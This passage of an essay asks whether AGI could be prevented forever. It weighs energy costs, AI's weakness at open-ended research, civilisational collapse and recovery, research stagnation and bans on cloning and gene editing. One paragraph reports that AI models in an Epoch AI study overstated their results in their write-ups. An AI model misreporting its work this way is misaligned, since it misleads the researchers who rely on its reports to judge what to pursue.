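This is too much for routine office work, but it isn't a barrier. The machine would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's electricity, and governments already run such computers. Physics also allows far better efficiency. In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Nobody knows how close to that limit engineers can get, but the brain already runs general intelligence on 20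 watts.

AGI also doesn't have to copy the brain, so the real gap in cost may be much smaller. In ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost at least seven times as much per game as the human players. That difference matters a great deal to an employer considering a machine, but the cost of computing is falling quickly, as MIT FutureTech's estimates show. High energy use could delay AGI or restrict it to the most valuable work, but it would prevent AGI only if the cost stayed above what anyone was willing to pay.

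### Open-ended work in 2026

None of these arguments establishes a barrier, so the tasks machines still fail at are better evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. No computer can check, for example, whether a research question was worth asking.

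In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested open-ended research by asking AI models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. Two models that had not seen the human method failed, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the human method. Because they knew of it, their results provide little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

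The two models that had not seen the method also overstated their results in their write-ups. This may matter more than their low scores, because a researcher who can't tell a weak result from a strong one doesn't know which idea to pursue next.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found a similar weakness. AI agents were given two research questions that people had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Although two questions and one training method are a very small sample, both studies found that the models could run experiments but not produce research that met a human standard.

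Landgrebe and Smith would expect this pattern. They attributed the program AlphaGo's mastery of the board game Go to the game's fixed rules, and denied that such success would carry over to the open world. But an immature technology would show the same pattern, because developers make the fastest progress where feedback is easy to get.

A learner needs feedback that shows when it is getting closer to its goal. *The subset parity learning problem* describes an imaginary box that says "warmer" or "colder" during a search but almost always answers at random, so anyone using it would learn practically nothing. If the feedback on open-ended work were that poor, machines might never learn to do it. But human researchers learn from failed experiments, supervisors and critical reviewers, so the feedback must be usable, even though it is slow and expensive.

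The expense may be manageable. Suppose a machine had to make a million attempts at research, and an expert had to spend a day judging each one. At $1,000 a day, the judging would cost a billion dollars, which the largest technology companies could afford, and it would take 4,000 experts about a year. If the machine needed a thousand times as many attempts, nobody could pay for the judging at today's prices, and developers would first have to find methods that learn from fewer examples. People learn from far fewer, so we know this is possible.

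If the gap were permanent, we would expect scores on open-ended work to stay flat through several generations of models and much larger budgets. Instead, the best score on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixfold. Those projects are more clearly defined than research, however, and in November none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the gap as permanent, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. The gap is more likely to be temporary than permanent, but the studies of research cover too few tasks and too short a period to show that it is closing.

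## Catastrophe, collapse and stagnation

Developers can close the gap in open-ended work only if civilisation lasts long enough. The forum commenter allowed that people might wipe themselves out first. But a catastrophe could kill billions of people and still only delay AGI.

Bostrom groups humanity's possible futures into four families:

- Extinction: the human species dies out.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers, over and over.
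- Plateau: technology levels off, near today's level or somewhat above it, and stays there.
- Posthumanity: technology or economic growth radically changes the human condition, for example by greatly lengthening life.

AGI would probably lead to the last of these. Extinction prevents AGI if it happens first. A single collapse prevents AGI only if the survivors' descendants can never rebuild, and Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse with that result. He thought even an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would be unlikely to cause extinction.

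An endless cycle of collapses would also prevent AGI if each collapse came before anyone built it. Bostrom doubts that such a cycle could last, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that saw the danger coming, without ever killing everyone.

### Rebuilding after a thousand years

The commenter's thousand-year halt could be voluntary or the result of a collapse. If people chose to stop AI research but kept their universities, factories and computers, they could resume it whenever they wanted. After a collapse, they would first have to rebuild an industrial economy, and a thousand years would be fairly quick for that.

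Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates how long people who have to start again as hunter-gatherers would take to industrialise. Under good conditions, he expects about 2,000 years to establish farming, another 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society and another 500 to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery for the Forethought Foundation, expects survivors to recover faster than civilization first developed because they would inherit books, tools and habits of thought. Her best guess is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000. Both assume recovery is between 3 and 90 times as fast as the original development. Most of that advantage comes from one factor, the survival of useful institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, her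 other factors would make recovery between half and nine times as fast as the original development.

There are good reasons to expect civilization to recover, whether quickly or slowly. People began farming independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended, about 11,700 years ago, so farming doesn't seem to require unusual luck. Books could also survive. Of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, Rodriguez counts about 80,000 in countries that would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries.

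Survivors would also have many chances to rebuild industry. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of 150 to 40,000 for the smallest human population that could sustain itself. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million. They might be too scattered to form one society, but only one group would have to rebuild industry for others to learn from it.

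History is more ambiguous. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a society's rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, according to Sabin Roman in *Theories and Models*. Many declines were gentler than that. According to an essay in Aeon, the Maya decline took three centuries, and writing, trade and city life continued until after the Spanish arrived. Jehn cites archaeological evidence that most prehistoric populations that shrank recovered within 100 to 500 years.

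But Bostrom points out that every collapse so far has been local. After the western Roman Empire fell, Europeans could still learn from Constantinople and later from the Islamic world. Survivors of a global collapse would have no such neighbours, so past recoveries are only weak evidence that they would recover.

### Why a second attempt could be harder

Industrial civilisation has used up much of the coal, oil and metal ore that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez thinks enough remains for at least one more attempt to industrialise after a collapse. A single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, and people can dig surface coal without advanced machinery. Survivors could also burn charcoal and melt down scrap metal. But she is much less sure that resources would last through many collapses.

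Skills are easier to lose than books. In a small population, each generation learns from only a few teachers, and most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher. In this way, islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Survivors of a catastrophe could read about making computer chips and still lack the practical knowledge to make them.

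Climate could be a more lasting obstacle. Baum and colleagues note that farming may need a warm and unusually stable climate, which the Earth may have had in only one of its last three warm periods. Rodriguez, who wrote her study in 2019 and 2020, has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder.

Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, has the best argument that repeated collapse could become permanent. Once a civilisation has nuclear weapons or similar technology, it risks destroying itself every year until it reaches safety. Each new civilisation has poorer resources than the last, so it takes longer to get through this dangerous period. Arepo calls the factor by which the period lengthens "friction". If the first civilisation needs N years and has an annual collapse risk r, the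 civilisation after k collapses succeeds with probability:

(1 − r)^(N × friction^k)

For Arepo, success means settling other star systems, but we can apply the same formula to AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation needs 100 years to get from nuclear weapons to AGI and has a 0.3% risk of collapse each year. The first attempt has a 74% chance of succeeding. If friction is 4, the second takes 400 years and has a 30% chance, and the third takes 1,600 years and has less than a 1% chance. The chance that anyone builds AGI after the first collapse is then only about 31%, even if people rebuild every time. It is about 96% if friction is 1.4, and 100% if resources do not matter.

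So the cycle can go on forever without a finely balanced cause, as long as each attempt is sufficiently harder than the last. But nobody knows the true friction, and Arepo doubts that we can estimate it even to within a factor of ten. Surviving knowledge could make a second attempt faster than the first. Scarce coal would also cause most of its delay early in industrialisation, before people had nuclear weapons, so that delay wouldn't expose them to nuclear war. Arepo's argument therefore gives good reason to take repeated collapse seriously, but not to expect a single collapse to end the chance of AGI.

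### Published estimates

Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery after a collapse. She assumes that survivors keep trying until they succeed or a natural disaster kills them all, with an annual extinction risk of 1 in 870,000. A much higher risk of 1 in 14,000 lowers her pessimistic estimate to between 32% and 93%. Even 32% looks too high, since the chance of surviving 33,000 years at that risk is only about 9%. But the 1 in 14,000 figure is an upper limit in the study she takes it from, and the true risk is probably much lower.

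These figures apply only after a collapse. Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is vary widely, and they measure different things. The best-known come from Bostrom, the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and Toby Ord. Participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks also gave estimates.

| Source and date | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Humanity fails to survive | Five centuries | 30% |
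| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | No limit | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation fails to survive | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction, or permanent loss of potential | 100 years | About 17% |

These figures are all judgements, with no record of similar events to check them against. Leslie's figure rests partly on the doomsday argument, a disputed attempt to infer humanity's lifespan from our place in the order of births. Rees's figure includes collapses from which people could recover. Bostrom warns that scholars who think the risks are severe are more likely to write books about them.

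Another problem with using these numbers for the trajectory argument is that they include catastrophes that would come after AGI and so could not prevent it. Ord's 17% includes a 10% chance of catastrophe from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In most such scenarios, the AI is at least as capable as people, so AGI already exists. If we treat the risks as independent and remove this one, Ord's total falls to about 7%. Some of the remaining risk would also come after AGI if developers build it within the century.

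### AI as a cause of collapse

AI could also prevent AGI by causing a catastrophe before it becomes general. Arepo includes "weaponised tool AI" among the technologies that could bring down a civilisation. A program could help someone design a deadly virus, or set off a nuclear war by misreading radar signals, without having general intelligence.

The chance of catastrophe depends partly on how people pursue AGI. Suppose that each year, if neither has happened yet, AGI has a 1% chance of arriving and permanent catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of occurring. AGI then has about a 91% chance of coming first. A race to build AGI that raised these yearly chances to 3% and 1% would reduce AGI's chance of coming first to 75%, even though AGI, if it came, would come sooner. If the race tripled both yearly chances, AGI's chance of coming first would stay at 91%.

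Faster progress could also make catastrophe less likely. Bostrom points out that the technologies behind the new dangers can also provide defences, such as better vaccines, and Arepo adds that slow progress leaves a civilisation exposed to its own weapons for longer. Whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk overall depends on the technology. An AI system that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both attackers and defenders, and its effect on the risk of collapse depends on who uses it first.

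### A plateau without a collapse

A civilisation could also avoid catastrophe but never reach AGI because its progress levels off. The commenter didn't consider this possibility. Bostrom doubts that technology will stop near its present level, since several long trends would have to end at a time of unusually fast change. He also considers what could cause a later plateau, after further growth.

Difficulty alone would not permanently prevent people from developing a technology. If each step towards it is feasible, people will eventually take them all, even if there are many. Bostrom allows one exception, for enormously complex systems that cannot tolerate errors. Engineers might never get such a system to work, because they could not build it by trial and error or test its parts separately.

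Today's AI is close to the opposite. Developers train neural networks by making vast numbers of small corrections, and a network usually still works when some of its internal settings are slightly wrong. An error in a very powerful system might be disastrous, but that would make AGI dangerous to build rather than impossible. Bostrom adds that complexity would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology. To prevent AGI, it would have to block only the routes to AGI, such as machine learning and brain emulation.

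Politics could cause a plateau too. Bostrom describes a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. If its policies stopped growth, there would be no outside rival to overtake it, and surveillance might protect it from revolt. It could halt progress deliberately by banning it, or accidentally through bad policies that nobody could reverse.

### Fewer discoveries per researcher

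Economists have found some evidence for a slower kind of stagnation. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors studied research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, and progress continued only because the number of researchers kept rising.

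The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument about a longer period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity has grown no faster than before. The forecaster elifland, in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), accepts the estimate of effort but doubts that economic statistics capture the results, since people pay little or nothing for many internet services. New approaches also bring new easy discoveries, as deep learning has done in AI. Research productivity may therefore have fallen less than the figures suggest, but these points don't explain away an 18-fold increase in the effort needed to improve chips, where the output is easy to count.

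A shrinking population would make this decline much more serious. Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that fertility rates already normal in much of the world would reduce the population faster and further than most people realise. They calculate that if the whole world adopted and kept the current US rate, births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350. In their book *After the Spike*, they fear that a world with fewer innovators would stagnate permanently.

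Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, worked out the consequences in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In a simple version of his model, technology improves at a rate g today, the number of researchers shrinks at a continuous rate η, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. However long people wait, the final level of technology, as a multiple of today's, is:

(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

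Figures for the US economy from Bloom and his co-authors imply that β is about 3, so doubling the level of technology makes each further percentage gain eight times as hard. If technology now improves by 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology will plateau at about 59% above today's level, even without a catastrophe or a ban.

AGI might still be achievable below this plateau. The 59% is an average for the whole economy, and computing has improved far faster than the average. The population might also stop shrinking. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group whose women had an average of nine children. A community of one million that doubled every 30 years would pass a billion in three centuries. MacAskill replies that modern secular culture has already weakened some high-fertility religious groups, so we can't assume that any will keep growing. But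 low fertility would have to prevail in every culture for centuries to cause permanent stagnation.

In 2022, MacAskill gave a 35% chance that growth would stagnate this century, whereas elifland and four other forecasters gave an average of 5%. Elifland disagreed with MacAskill mostly because of AI. He gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and thought stagnation would follow in a quarter of the remaining cases, which makes his own estimate 5%. That estimate isn't independent evidence that stagnation won't prevent AGI, because it already assumes that powerful AI will probably arrive. If it doesn't, his estimate is 25% and MacAskill's is about 52%. Both men also used "stagnation" to mean slower economic growth, which might only delay AGI. Elifland gave less than a 2% chance to a stagnation of 10,000 years or more.

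### When machines do the research

Bloom and Jones assumed that discoveries come from people. If machines can do research, the number of researchers depends on how many chips factories can make, and a falling birth rate matters much less. But a machine that could completely replace human researchers would be AGI or close to it, so when we ask whether stagnation will prevent AGI, we can count only what less capable AI contributes.

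If AI did 80% of the work in every research project almost instantly, and people still had to do the other 20%, each researcher could finish five times as many projects. This would offset about 160 years of a workforce shrinking by 1% a year, but only about 30 years of research productivity halving every 13 years. After those 30 years, AI would have to take over more of the work to keep progress from slowing.

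AI already does a large share of the work in some fields. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an internal Claude model found a counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. A plateau would therefore have to begin soon to stop AI well short of AGI. That could still happen if people were needed for a small part of the work, such as choosing which question to pursue or recognising a weak result. Epoch AI's models failed at tasks like these when they tried to invent a training method. The number of people available for that part would then limit progress, however fast AI became at everything else.

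## Human cloning as a test of a lasting moral ban

Even if AI keeps improving, people could refuse to build AGI. Garrison Lovely cites human cloning as evidence that people can hold back a tempting technology, while the forum commenter expects them to give in eventually.

### From Dolly to the bans

In 1996, researchers at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. They removed the nucleus, which contains most of the DNA, from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from a ewe that had been dead for several years, and gave it a jolt of electricity to start it dividing. According to *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), a New Atlantis report that opposes all human cloning, they made 277 cloned embryos this way. About 90% stopped developing too early to be implanted, and Dolly was the only lamb born.

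The news came out in February 1997, and people immediately began to discuss cloning humans. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Stanford law professor Greely (2020) recounts in *Human reproductive cloning* that other governments hurried to ban it or to announce that they already had. In 2005, the United Nations General Assembly called on its members to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

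That declaration is not binding. Diplomats had hoped for a treaty, but in 2003 they voted 80 to 79 to delay discussion of one by two years. They agreed on banning cloned babies, but about 40 countries, led by Costa Rica, also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, and others refused. The same disagreement has helped keep the US Congress from passing a ban. The New Atlantis, for example, rejects any law that would forbid only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb, because scientists would then have to destroy the embryos they made.

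As a result, the law varies widely from place to place. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and a Council of Europe protocol forbids it in the countries that have ratified it. In the United States, some states ban it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over it nationwide. Greely found in 2020 that many countries had never banned it, and that the laws had hardly changed in two decades.

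### The predictions of 1997 to 2002

Many people in those years thought a human clone was inevitable. Karpf collected examples from old issues of *WIRED*. In June 1997, Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that fear of clones was "just another form of racism". The March 1998 cover showed Katy, an imaginary girl whom biologists in the accompanying story had cloned in secret. The February 2001 cover carried a prediction that someone would clone a human within 12 months. Michael Bishop, president of the cloning company Infigen, was sure that somebody already had, because it was "too bloody easy".

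Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. In December 2002, the Raëlians, a religious group who believed aliens had told them to clone people, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. By 2004 their company claimed 14 clones, but it never allowed independent tests of any.

Karpf thinks these forecasters believed in a myth of the lone scientific genius. Cloning takes a laboratory, money and a team. The biologists in the *WIRED* story would all have had to deceive their university for years and risk their careers on a procedure that had worked once in 277 attempts. This explains well why university scientists did not try it.

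But human cloning also faced a technical obstacle. Until 2013, cloned human embryos stopped growing after a few cell divisions, and a South Korean team that reported otherwise in 2004 had faked its results. The forecasters were wrong about the biology as well as about people's willingness to break rules. Their failed forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a moral ban can hold back a technology that works.

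### What scientists can do now

Lovely wrote in July 2025 that human cloning had been technically possible for over a decade. This is true of embryos. In 2013, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and other laboratories soon did the same. According to The New Atlantis, about one in five of the cloned embryos in the 2013 experiments survived to the blastocyst stage, which a normal embryo reaches five or six days after fertilisation. About half of embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) get that far. As far as Greely could tell in 2020, nobody had put a cloned human embryo into a womb.

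For the later stages, the best evidence comes from monkeys. Mitalipov's team failed to produce a cloned monkey, but a Chinese team succeeded in 2018. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* describes how researchers in 2019 used cells from a monkey that had already been born, as anyone cloning a living person would have to. They obtained five clones, according to the review *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports two attempts with rhesus monkeys.

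| Reported | Species | Cloned embryos transferred | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Rhesus monkey | 67 | 5 | None |
| 2018 | Long-tailed macaque | About 80 | 6 | 2 |
| 2019 | Long-tailed macaque | 325 | 16 | 5 |
| 2024, usual method | Rhesus monkey | 484 | 22 | 1, which died within a day |
| 2024, new method | Rhesus monkey | 11, from 113 cloned embryos | 2 | 1, healthy after two years |

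The 2019 team used 65 surrogate mothers. If human cloning worked equally well, each birth would take about 65 embryos and 13 women, most of whom would not become pregnant or would lose the pregnancy. Liao and colleagues traced many of the losses to faulty placentas. Their new method was to move the inner cells of a cloned embryo into the outer layer of an ordinary embryo, and that layer then formed the placenta. The result is promising but comes from a single animal, and using the method on people would require destroying an ordinary human embryo for each clone transferred.

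Clones that survive to birth are often unhealthy. The New Atlantis cites a survey of earlier studies in which typically 10% or fewer of cloned mice and pigs had defects, but the median for cattle was 44%. Nobody knows where humans would fall in this range.

Cloning a person would therefore probably work if someone tried often enough. Wolf Reik, a biologist quoted in First Things' *Sound and “Ethical” Fury Against Human Cloning Signifying Nothing*, also expected it to work, but thought it might take "many, many attempts". No fertility clinic would accept such risks in any other treatment. Lovely's "over a decade" also overstates how long the whole procedure has been feasible, since the first monkeys cloned this way were born only about seven and a half years before he wrote.

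### Why nobody has cloned a person

The commenter says people hold back because they think cloning is wrong. Polls do show strong and consistent opposition to cloning children, and governments banned it long before anyone could do it. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because many countries have no ban. Greely finds it a real mystery that nobody has even announced an attempt in one of those countries.

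Danger is another possible explanation. The biologist Azim Surani, whom First Things also quotes, said that the ban was agreed because most of the embryos in such animal experiments are abnormal. In 1997, a US federal commission also gave safety as the reason for its consensus against cloning a child. This objection is hard to overcome because nobody could show that cloning people was safe without first putting real children at risk. It might still fade if results in monkeys improved enough. People had similar fears about IVF until 1978, when the first baby conceived that way was born healthy.

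There may also be little demand for cloning, because other techniques do most of what people wanted from it. Couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos or use a donor. Researchers who wanted tissue that matched a patient now reprogram the patient's skin cells into stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. When the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said in July 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", he had only made stem cells of this kind, as Landymore (2026) points out in *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”*.

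None of these techniques helps someone who wants a copy of a particular person. Greely mentions parents who have lost a child and billionaires with large egos. Several companies clone pets, so at least a small market exists for copies of animals. The human market might be small too, since a clone would be a baby with the same genes who would grow up to be a different person.

Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but answer that too little time has passed. They write that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation and would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a serious competitive advantage. A country that cloned its best physicists, for example, would have to raise and educate the children before it gained anything, and they might not choose physics. Barnett and colleagues overstate how long cloning has been feasible,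 so their case is stronger than they claim.

These explanations overlap, since many people think cloning is wrong partly because it would harm the children. Danger and weak demand probably explain most of the restraint. Moral disapproval adds to it, because the few people who might be tempted would face consequences for trying.

### What would separate the explanations

Another decade without human clones would not tell us much by itself, because every explanation is compatible with it. We would learn more if cloning monkeys became as safe as IVF, since that would remove one of the causes and leave the others in place.

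| Main reason for restraint | What we would expect if cloning became as safe as IVF |
|---|---|
| People think cloning is wrong | Hardly anyone clones a person even where it is legal, and more countries ban it |
| Cloning is dangerous | Clinics in countries without a ban offer it within a few years |
| Few people want it, or other techniques are enough | It is available, but has few customers |
| Too little time has passed | Little change until cloning offers a quicker advantage |

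To test the last explanation, its supporters would have to say in advance how large an advantage would be enough.

Nobody can observe this yet for cloning. The closest case is heritable gene editing, in which scientists change an embryo's DNA and the resulting child can pass on the changes. It raises many of the same moral objections as cloning, but it is improving faster and more people want it.

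### He Jiankui's edited babies

In 2012, biologists described how to edit genes with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. In November 2018, the public learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had used it on human embryos to try to make the resulting children resistant to HIV. Twin girls had already been born, and a third edited child was born some months later. At the end of 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

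Lovely cites the prison sentence as evidence that restraint works. It does seem to have deterred others, since nobody has announced another edited baby. But the case also supports the commenter, because one scientist broke the ban only six years after the tool became available. Still, a moral ban can survive being broken once. Editing did not become normal after the three children were born, and governments could still punish the next offender.

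### Pressure on the bans in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have since begun to challenge the ban on edited babies. Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics were considering embryo editing in 2025, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, that the new company hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

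Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is still illegal in the United States and many other countries. The American ban depends on a clause that Congress first added to a spending bill in 2015 and has to keep renewing. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the rules. Tie has also suggested that the federal ban could be avoided through state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

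Better methods are weakening the safety objection. In a 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. Newer tools change DNA without cutting both strands, and in one study of ordinary body cells, fewer than one edit in 500 caused an unintended insertion or deletion. In 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used such a tool on single-cell human embryos, though not to start a pregnancy. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could “Open the Floodgates”* that the genome-editing researcher Alexis Komor said the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement".

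A serious remaining problem is that doctors can't be sure all of an edited embryo's cells are healthy. An edit often reaches some cells and misses others, and doctors can safely remove only a few for testing.

The medical need for heritable editing is also small. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders found that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to couples who would pass a disorder on to every embryo. Almost all other couples could choose a healthy embryo by screening. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting that heritable editing is useful only for enhancement, such as having a smarter baby. Experts doubt that editing could greatly improve a trait as complex as intelligence, but if it could, far more parents would want it.

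Opponents are trying to strengthen the ban. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main gene-editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for this purpose. But a journalist's column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society in 2026 describes scientists who privately favour editing embryos but are mostly too timid to say so. Disapproval is evidently still strong enough to keep them quiet, though some of it may be less sincere than it looks.

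The ban on cloning people is under less pressure. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the founders of a startup called R3 Bio had pitched growing brainless human clones as bodies that might one day receive the brains of old or ill people. According to Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, the company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", although a co-founder defended the team's right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions". The company later said that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) notes that this statement does not address whether the press coverage was accurate.

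José Cibelli, among the first scientists to try to clone human embryos, told MIT Technology Review that such a project would be illegal and unsafe, and that without an artificial womb, a woman would have to agree to carry an abnormal fetus. The idea still matters for the argument about demand because, if a cloned body could extend its owner's life, cloning would offer rich people something they want very much, within their own lifetimes.

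So far, people have pushed hardest against the ban on gene editing, where the technique is improving and the hoped-for benefits are larger. We would expect this if danger and weak demand explain most of the restraint on cloning. But the companies are asking governments to change the rules or looking for legal ways around them, so the rules still have some force.

### What one case can show about "forever"

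A ban's survival so far is weak evidence that it is permanent. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the ban on cloning people is permanent, and assume that otherwise it has a 2% chance of failing each year. Thirty years without a clone would raise our confidence that it is permanent to only about 17%. If we count only the nearly nine years since the first cloned monkeys, it would rise to about 12%. It would take about 110 years without a failure to reach 50%, and about 220 to reach 90%.

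These figures depend on the assumed 2%. If temporary bans usually last for many centuries, we would learn little even from 220 years. The record so far is much better evidence against the *WIRED* forecasters. If someone had an even chance of cloning a person each year, as they predicted, the chance of nine years without a clone would be about one in 500.

The history of cloning therefore gives us no good reason to expect a permanent ban or to rule one out. The commenter is right about the first point but offers no evidence that the ban will fail.

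Even a permanent ban on cloning would be limited evidence about AGI. Cloning is fairly easy to give up because most people don't need it, whereas AGI could be profitable as soon as it worked. A ban on AGI might also have to be stricter, because a single successful violation might end it, whereas the ban on edited babies stayed in place after He Jiankui violated it.

If people clone a human one day, what that shows about moral bans will depend on why they did it. If cloning becomes safe and governments allow it because they no longer see any harm in it, the ban will have ended because the main reason for it had gone. That would not show that people give up a ban while they still believe the danger is real. The commenter would have much stronger evidence if people cloned a child while the risks were still severe and most of the world still thought it wrong.

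## What makes a prohibition hold, and whether one could hold for AGI

Few people want a clone, so a ban on cloning requires little sacrifice. A better guide to AGI would be a technology that people did without even though it promised large benefits. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from three of them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

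One is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Another is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. The third is nuclear power.

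Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives a longer list. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people usually think.

Korzekwa's one large doubt about these cases is that much of the value would have gone to the public, and nobody could have collected it. A company that cooled the planet, for example, couldn't charge everyone who benefited. An AGI's developer could charge for the AGI's work, so the temptation to build it would be much stronger.

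### When breaking a ban pays

Suppose a company or government is considering whether to break a ban. Success would be worth B, the attempt costs C, and there is a chance p that others stop it in time and impose a penalty S. Breaking the ban pays if:

(1 − p)B > C + pS

Suppose the attempt costs $1 billion and the authorities stop half of all violators. If success is worth $10 billion, a penalty of $8 billion is enough to deter the attempt. If success is worth $1 trillion, the penalty has to be almost $1 trillion. Stopping 90% of violators would reduce the necessary penalty to nothing in the first case and to $110 billion in the second.

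Seven conditions that help a ban to last follow from this:

- Weak or slow benefits: B is small, because people care less about distant gains.
- Good substitutes: B is only the advantage over the next best thing.
- Small gains from defecting: B stays small even for someone who breaks the ban while everyone else obeys it.
- Visible violations: p is high.
- Scarce inputs: C is high, and suppliers know who is buying.
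- Stigma: S includes lost careers, customers and allies as well as fines.
- Few capable actors: there are fewer chances for someone to break the ban.

The last condition matters because a ban on AGI might fail after a single violation. If 20 actors each have a 0.1% chance a year of successfully breaking it, the ban has about a 14% chance of lasting a century. With two such actors, the chance is 82%.

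### Six attempts at restraint

| Technology | What helped | What worked against restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Scarce uranium and plutonium, visible tests, stigma | Huge military advantage, no substitute | Nine countries have them, but most programmes ended without a bomb |
| Biological weapons | Stigma, limited use in battle | Cheap inputs, easy to hide | Most countries gave them up, but the Soviet Union cheated |
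| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Few laboratories, agreement among leading scientists | Large medical benefits | A short moratorium, then regulation |
| Nuclear power | Other fuels, visible plants, fear of accidents | Steady electricity without carbon emissions | Bans in some countries, expansion in others |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Good substitutes, few manufacturers, gases that scientists can measure in the air | Large existing industry | Almost complete phase-out |
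| Strong encryption, 1990s | Hardly anything | Free to copy, easy to hide, useful to business | US controls collapsed within five years |

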